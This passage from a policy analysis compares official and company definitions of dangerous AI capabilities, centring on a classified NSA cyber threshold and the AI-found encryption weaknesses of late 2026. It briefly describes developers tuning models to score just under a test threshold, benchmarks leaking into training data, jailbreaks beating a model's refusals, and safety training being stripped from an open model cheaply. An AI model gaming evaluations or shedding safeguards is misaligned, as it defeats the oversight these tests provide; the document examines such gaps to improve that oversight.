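Developers might also aim just below a known threshold. When the Commerce Department set performance limits for chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just under them. An AI company could do something similar if it knew, for example, that the threshold was 60 successful attacks out of 100 and its model completed 63. Public tests also tend to leak into training data. OpenAI suspected this had happened with some of the flaws it used to test Astra.

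These are good reasons to classify the test questions, but they apply less strongly to the standard itself. OpenAI published its definition of Critical capability without revealing an exploit. The government could publish a similarly detailed description and keep the target systems, the scoring and the flaws classified.

Keeping the threshold secret also does little to stop developers who design models to fall just below it, because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The companies with the strongest motive to exploit the threshold may therefore learn more about it than Congress or the public. Without a public standard, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats two companies' models alike, the same problem as with the June 12 directive.

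### Coverage gaps and the NSA's double role

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The first is the most serious, because a careless developer is the least likely to volunteer. Foreign companies may have no reason to volunteer at all. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still did well on a hacking test, and anyone can download its weights.

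Federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would also become a target for spies. Participating companies may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order gives the director the "determination" of the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to particular models, leaving that to "the Federal Government". In practice, the NSA will probably dominate both decisions because it has the classified tests and the staff to run them.

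The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable.

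This would be a good check on technical errors but a weaker one on the NSA's own interests, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of these centers. A congressional committee with access to the classified results would be better placed to ask whether the NSA had set the threshold to suit itself.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none. Trusted partners get early access, so if two electricity companies run the same control software and only one is a partner, that company can search for flaws weeks before the other. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could show political favoritism, for example by giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee.

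### Is the system a license in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points to the export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6, and concludes that the president now decides what standards models must meet and when companies may release them. It says this starkly contradicts the clause against mandatory licensing.

The order's wording narrows the contradiction. The clause applies only to "this section", and a later provision preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Commerce based the June 12 directive on export law, so it could restrict a model without violating the order.

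The argument that the order works like licensing in practice is stronger. After the June shutdown and the July warning from Kessler, the export-control chief, a developer is likely to treat a request as an instruction. A formal license would at least come with written criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, so a developer may face much of the burden of licensing with few of its protections.

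The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It asks Congress to require disclosure, allow courts to review restrictions, and perhaps give itself the power to override them. These requests don't depend on whether the administration has abused its power, and Congress could grant them while keeping the tests secret.

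VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The Axios article names neither the models nor its sources. If the report is accurate, the Center's charge understates how far the practice has gone. VandeHei approves of the NSA's involvement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

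### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes an executive order from the same day that directed agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI. Official statements since then use "SI models" where earlier ones would have used "AI models", so the term does not indicate that a model is unusually capable.

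The Accord's commitments are voluntary. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

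Neither deadline comes with a definition of a dangerous capability. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether managers ignored the results. But if the company's framework has no cyber threshold, as Anthropic's does not, an auditor who checks only compliance will not count the omission as a fault. The January standards could require a cyber threshold, but they cover internal controls, which suggests they will set rules about procedure.

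The Accord also includes a general promise that officials can cite. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, cited it during the encryption scare of December 2026. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), he called on frontier companies to "act responsibly and in the best interest of the American people". An official could apply a promise that broad to almost any capability.

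### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method is practical for recovering the primes from a product of several hundred digits. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it. NIST has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematical problems, which quantum computers should not be able to solve.

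Two AI findings became public within a week, and many people confused them. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic released papers describing a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Anthropic said the attack posed no practical danger, and independent cryptographers agreed.

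The details of the second finding remain secret. On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own release that day was more alarming and described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two statements are compatible because a weakness can be serious in the long run without causing widespread harm right away.

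On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said that three things were unaffected or unrelated:

- the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards;
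- they posed no immediate threat to the public;
- they had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers of the previous Monday.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the main claim. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery "is new" and "is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed the centre, so his statement is useful confirmation, though not a public test.

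Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also have not said whether the flaws break the algorithms or only weaken assumptions behind them. People online speculated that RSA, a widely used method based on large primes, was already broken. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

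Secrecy is easier to justify for a method of breaking an encryption algorithm than for the NSA's threshold. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the algorithm, and replacing the algorithm everywhere takes years. Publishing the method would help attackers long before defenders could finish replacing it. Publishing the threshold would reveal how capable a covered model must be, which wouldn't help anyone decrypt a message.

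Withholding even the algorithms' names has drawbacks, though. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to make major upgrades, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak. Official guidance reduces the problem by telling operators of classified and military networks to remove several older methods at once. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some of these methods are widely used to secure websites.

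Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move to post-quantum encryption, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An earlier order brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

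### The reported requests to pause

Accounts of what the NSA asked companies to do come mainly from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause their encryption work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request.

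| Unnamed sources | Closest statement on the record |
|---|---|
| The NSA asked the companies to pause work on code-breaking | The NSA disputes the reports and says it isn't slowing AI |
| Anthropic has been waiting since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November | Anthropic and OpenAI say they restricted access to the findings; they don't mention a pause |
| The labs have not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough compute | The findings are not an immediate threat |
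| The NSA may require security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at major findings | OpenAI's Sam Altman says the government rightly decides "who sees what when" |

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the NSA's response of December 8. The response may not rule out a narrower request, since an agency could ask for a pause in one field of mathematics and still believe it wasn't slowing AI as a whole. Several news organizations reported such requests within days of each other, though they may have relied on some of the same sources. Altman's remarks are also more consistent with a request than with none. The NSA probably did ask for something, but we don't know the exact terms or whether any company felt free to refuse.

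One reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A short pause would keep the labs from producing more work that could be stolen and give them time to improve security.

The objection is that other countries can do the same mathematics. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If an American lab found a weakness in September, a rival 90 days behind could find it in December, about six months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems and years before the federal deadline.

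A long pause would also stop useful checks on the replacements. Anthropic's papers on ML-KEM and ML-DSA came from this kind of research and tested the standards everyone is now being told to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI defend such work, arguing that cryptography earns trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break" it. The evidence therefore favors a brief pause to secure the findings, followed by research under strict controls. Requiring American security clearances would make that research harder, because many of the companies' experts are foreign. According to one of Reuters' sources, some could lose access to their own work.

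No official has linked the encryption findings to the threshold in Executive Order 14409. Section 3 refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention cryptography or a power to pause research. If the NSA's benchmarks measure only how well a model breaks into software, a model that finds a weakness in widely used encryption could score below the threshold.

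## How the definitions compare

The table compares the nine cases on the seven parts of a complete definition. "None" means the document or decision does not specify that part.

| Case | Domain | Level of ability | Whose ability | Baseline | Size of harm | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | CBRN, cyber, evading control | "Serious risk" | Non-experts, for CBRN only | None | None | Commerce sets the compute filter | Reports to government |
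| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Cyber, biology, chemical weapons, loss of control, disinformation | "Meaningfully assist" | Non-state actors, for weapons | None | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Each company | Safeguards, or no release |
| EU AI Act and Code | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, rights | Equal to the most advanced models; companies set tiers | Malicious actors, for CBRN | None | Large scale, no figure | Commission for the category, companies for the tiers | Testing, reports, fines |
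| Company frameworks | Biology, AI research, usually cyber | Written tiers | From novices to expert teams | A past date, where stated | OpenAI: thousands of deaths; others: no figure | The company | Safeguards or a halt |
| OpenAI's rating of Astra | Cyber | Unknown flaws exploited in many hardened systems | The model's own | None | As in OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Stricter safeguards, limited access |
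| State laws and FRONTIER Act | CBRN, cyber, unsupervised crime, evading control | None | Anyone's | Public information | Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Developers; Commerce in an emergency | Published frameworks, reports; federal bill adds suspension |
| China's frameworks | Weapons knowledge, cyber, loss of control | Official: none; Shanghai AI Laboratory: yellow and red lines | Mostly none | None | None | Regulators; developers for the laboratory's lines | Measures matched to the grade, mostly voluntary |
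| June 2026 export order | Cyber, by later accounts | None | Foreign military intelligence | None | None | Commerce | License for each transfer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | Classified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | NSA director | Voluntary early access |

All nine cases specify who decides and what happens as a result. Most of the gaps are in the middle columns, which contain the information an outsider would need to check the decision.

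### The common core and the disagreements

Cyberattack is the only danger that appears in every row, though CBRN weapons and loss of control appear in most. The three cases that concern cyberattack alone all date from 2026. CSIS's guide to model evaluation suggests two reasons why hacking came first. It happens entirely on computers, whereas a biological attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Developers can also easily check whether code works, so training improves this skill quickly.

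State legislation was late to include loss of control, which Executive Order 14110 had covered in 2023. According to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, all the state bills it studied covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill followed.

**Manipulation.** The EU's Code treats manipulation as a danger equal to the others, Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for it, and China regulates influence on public opinion directly. American laws leave it out. One argument for leaving it out, from CSIS's guide, is that a model can write any amount of propaganda but its user still needs an audience. This argument is stronger for a person acting alone than for a government with a television network, which already has an audience.

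Only the EU definition includes violations of fundamental rights. A model that helped employers across Europe screen out disabled applicants could pose a systemic risk under that definition, but it would fall outside the others and be handled under ordinary discrimination law.

**Self-improvement.** The leading companies have detailed thresholds for automated AI research, and the EU's Code lists it among the capabilities to consider. The American statutes do not name it. They would cover a model that doubled its developer's rate of progress only if someone could foresee it leading to a disaster in one of the ways the statutes list.

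**Size of harm.** OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is in the thousands of deaths, and the thresholds in the state laws start at more than 50. The EU has no figure for systemic risk, but its Code gives a developer ten days to report a serious incident that involves a single death. The American figures define which risks a developer must plan for, while the European one determines which incidents it must report. Even so, a European regulator would hear about many failures that an American one would not.

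Few of the texts state a baseline, meaning the money, skills and equipment an attacker has before using AI. CSIS's guide compares these resources to the lower rungs of a ladder, and AI to whatever rungs it adds. A model that explains uranium enrichment leaves an ordinary person no closer to a bomb, because that person has no centrifuges. For a country with a civilian nuclear industry, advice on arranging centrifuges might supply one of the last missing rungs. A definition without a baseline cannot distinguish these two users.

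### Three imagined models

Three invented models show how much depends on these choices. Suppose all three are on sale in California and the EU.

- The **general model** took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developer has $2 billion in yearly revenue. Nobody has yet tested it for dangerous abilities.
- The **sequence model** took 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it on DNA and protein data. It designs sequences and cannot hold a conversation.
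- The **open hacking model** took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It comes from a small company that publishes its weights, and it breaks into computers as well as the best closed models do.

| Rule | General model | Sequence model | Open hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, while in force | Report required | Report required | No report, though it fits the cyber example |
| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Only if the developer signed | Mentioned at Bletchley, no duty | Only if the developer signed |
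| EU AI Act | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Company frameworks, including OpenAI's Critical level | Only if the developer has one | Only if the developer has one | Only if the developer has one |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Covered, heaviest duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, no outside assessor | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's official rules | Registration if it serves the Chinese public | No binding rule | No binding rule on its hacking skill |
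| June 2026 export order | No rule; Commerce acts case by case | No rule; Commerce acts case by case | No rule; Commerce acts case by case |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on a secret test | Not covered | Probably over the threshold, but outside the framework |

The general model exceeds both compute thresholds. Its training used 30 times the EU's figure and three times the American one, so its developer has duties before anyone knows what the model can do. If tests then show that the model is poor at hacking and biology, the developer will have done a lot of paperwork for a harmless product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would not need an outside assessor, because the bill requires one only for companies with more than $5 billion.

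Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded, is the only binding rule that ever clearly covered the sequence model. The order required a report at 10^23 operations, and the model used ten times that many. The EU can designate smaller models, but this power probably doesn't extend to the sequence model because it isn't general-purpose.

CSIS's guide describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The work needed expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so it fits the 2024 Memorandum's phrase about accelerating development much better than it fits definitions about novices. No AI rule is in force, but one remaining check is screening by the companies that make the DNA. According to the guide, the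 government has still not finished its updated framework for screening DNA orders, which was due in August 2025.

California considered a partial remedy in a draft of SB 53, quoted in CSIS's comparison. The attorney general would have warned the legislature if small developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required a new vote. The process would have been slow, but it would have made an official responsible for looking for such risks. Legislators dropped the provision.

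The EU covers the open hacking model but may still be unable to do much about it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200 of compute. A regulator who tests the safety of the original model therefore learns little about the versions in circulation a month later.

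The open hacking model was trained with half the compute needed to fall under American compute rules. A Michigan bill in CSIS's comparison might still cover it. The bill applies to models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if their developers spent over $100 million on compute in the previous year. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the model's final training run costs about $70 million. The bill would apply if the company also spent about $30 million on experiments and other models.

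Executive Order 14409 targets this kind of skill, but the White House framework implementing the order excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An industry adviser told Axios that the framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation, was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, although the rest of the system is voluntary (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could therefore download an open model, test it and find that it exceeds the threshold, but the order does not require any further action.

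CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current state law. The three examples are consistent with this, since EU rules cover two of the models and California's cover one. Neither covers the sequence model, which possibly has the worst potential consequences of the three.

### Would any definition have flagged the encryption findings?

Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption. These findings are a harder test of the definitions because they are real and few drafters had them in mind. A useful definition would have required someone to raise the alarm while the findings were still known only inside a company, but none of the nine definitions clearly did.

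Definitions built around software flaws poorly fit weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The cyber example in Executive Order 14110 describes a model that finds and exploits software flaws, but a program can carry out an encryption algorithm perfectly and still be insecure if the mathematics is weak. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level also requires working exploits, and a company that had found a mathematical weakness but lacked the computing power to use it would not have any. The other way, a new kind of attack on hardened targets, fits better, though it too describes an attack that the model can plan and carry out.

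Broader definitions are better at covering the finding. The 2023 order's general test, a "serious risk" to security, would cover it, and so would Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" if its evaluators thought to look for it. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence would probably cover it too, but the Act's research exemption may protect a model still in the laboratory. Anthropic's policy addresses the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which fairly describes what would follow if encryption failed everywhere, but the policy has no cyber threshold.

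The definitions based on harm correctly identify dangerous capabilities, but few duties follow from them. A method for forging bank transfers could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage in one night, so it could be a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill's urgent reporting duty applies to incidents, which do not include discoveries. SB 53 requires regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its cyberattack clause does not cover a thief who steals the method and uses it himself.

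China's framework has no specific threshold for breaking encryption. The Commerce Department could have sent another letter, but only after someone told it there was a reason to. Whether the NSA's benchmarks include this kind of mathematics is secret.

The government found out from the companies. VandeHei reports that they informed both the NSA and CAISI, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic skills before release partly to give defenders time. The companies' disclosures gave officials months of warning, more than any of the nine definitions guaranteed. A company that never ran such tests, or ran them and didn't report the results, might not have broken any rule.

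The definition in CSIS's guide would have covered the encryption finding. The guide calls a capability dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Encryption constrains almost every thief and spy, and the finding weakened it even if nobody could yet break a message. But the definition is also broad enough to include a good translation program, which removes an obstacle for a foreign fraudster. The guide therefore reserves "significantly dangerous" for changes that let more people reach the harmful result, or make it substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. Officials would still have a great deal to judge.

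### Examples, tiers, harm, compute and secret tests

The definitions use five methods, and each is strong where another is weak.

| Method | Precision | Early warning | Public accountability | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples (Executive Order 14110, Seoul) | Low, because they set no level | After training | High: anyone can read them | Medium: no number to stay under, but much to argue about |
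| Tiers (company frameworks, EU Code) | Medium to high | After some training, usually before release | Medium: the wording is public, most of the evidence is not | Low if the company writes and applies them |
| Harm (state laws, FRONTIER Act) | High after a disaster, low before one | Only if someone predicts the harm | High: legislators vote on the figures | Medium: a developer can call the harm unforeseeable |
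| Compute (US and EU thresholds) | High, but about size instead of danger | Best: before training | High | Low: efficient training and distillation |
| Secret test (Executive Order 14409) | Unknown to the public | After training, if the NSA can get the model | Very low | High, except against companies that learn their results |

More precise definitions give less early warning. The number of operations used to train a model can be known before training starts, but it doesn't show whether the model can hack. Tests that do show this can only be run once the model exists.

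A developer can also stop just short of a precise limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. The phrase "serious risk" sets no exact limit, but a company that doesn't want a rule to cover it can argue for months about what the phrase means.

Toh and Jain suggest that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run should bring a model under the rules, but a small one should not exempt it. They would place each model in the highest tier indicated by any one of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. Compute would count as one sign of capability. This rule would flag all three imagined models: the general model for its compute, the sequence model for its field, and the open hacking model for its test results.

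Having four ways for a model to enter a tier is an advantage over most existing texts, which have only one. But because there is no way to leave a tier, a modest program that schedules repairs at a power station could end up and remain under strict controls because of where it is used. The rule also provides no way to find a small developer that nobody has noticed.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. They describe self-assignment by developers as fast but unverified, and thresholds set by law as authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that certifies models against published tests. The EU has part of this arrangement, since companies write the tiers and the AI Office can challenge them. The United States has no civilian body with that power.

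The sharpest conflict is between accountability and resistance to evasion. The White House has kept the framework for Executive Order 14409 secret. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Secrecy affects some companies more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. An unknown threshold is worse for a start-up than a strict one, because the start-up cannot plan for a test it has never seen. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

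### Is national security the right frame?

Since 2023, federal policy on dangerous capabilities has moved toward the intelligence agencies. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on which dangers are being considered.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that Executive Order 14409 considers only cyber risks and omits privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to steal data, but it does not address the personal information that companies collect to train their models or the profiles those models can produce. An intelligence agency is also poorly suited to notice that omission, since profiling people is part of its work.

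The defenders' best argument is the NSA's competence. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. That is probably an exaggeration, since CAISI also tests frontier models, but few civilian agencies employ codebreakers. The order's security focus also produces practical help. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

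*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also defends the government benchmark, calling it a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. The claim has some merit because, unlike a count of operations, a test of hacking ability measures the danger. But the comparison holds only for hacking, and Biden's 2024 Memorandum had also ordered tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers.

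Hickok accepts that there is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, but she objects to the lack of openness in the rest of the process. When the government approves drugs or checks the safety of cars, it publishes at least some criteria, consults the public or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also cites news reports that the administration asked CAISI, a civilian agency that used to explain its results, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the reports are accurate, the secrecy now extends beyond the NSA's tests.

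The most radical criticism is that the security frame lowers the standard of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China lets AI companies decide how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts measure a risk and elected institutions decide whether to accept it.

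Engineers in older industries grade a safety system by how often it fails when needed. The loosest grade allows up to one failure in ten demands, and the strictest allows at most one in 10,000. On their own, Astra's refusals failed against 8.5% of OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which is just within the loosest grade. This comparison is unfair to Astra because OpenAI adds other safeguards and chose prompts that were meant to succeed, but it is also generous because Astra faces opponents who keep trying, while a pressure valve does not.

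Khlaaf and Myers West wrote mainly about military systems, and they treated many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before Astra broke into a hardened operating system. Their point about who sets the limit does not depend on that view, and recent events provide some support for it. Just Security reports that Trump pulled a draft of Executive Order 14409 hours before a planned signing in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before its release to partners, while the version he signed gives it 30.

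With the encryption findings, by contrast, officials reportedly asked companies to pause profitable research because they feared that China might steal it. The same rivalry shortened one review and stopped another line of work, so a security framing does not always lower standards. Its effect depends on whether officials are more afraid of falling behind or of theft, and the public rarely learns which concern prevailed.

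The frame also brings legal power, at least in principle. Executive Order 14110 and the June directive both used powers from existing laws, and they are the only two of the nine cases in which federal officials imposed binding duties on AI developers. But Just Security notes in another analysis that Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that would let the government require licenses, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without such a statute.

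Relying on borrowed power creates other problems. One president ended the 2023 reporting duties with a signature, and Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls within 18 days. The Brennan Center (2026) called the June ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might be a preview of how the new order would work. Hickok expects that foreign businesses will hesitate to depend on models that Washington can switch off overnight, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify those models. Congress could give a civilian agency the power to restrict a model, with published criteria and a right to appeal, and still let the NSA run the tests that require secret information.
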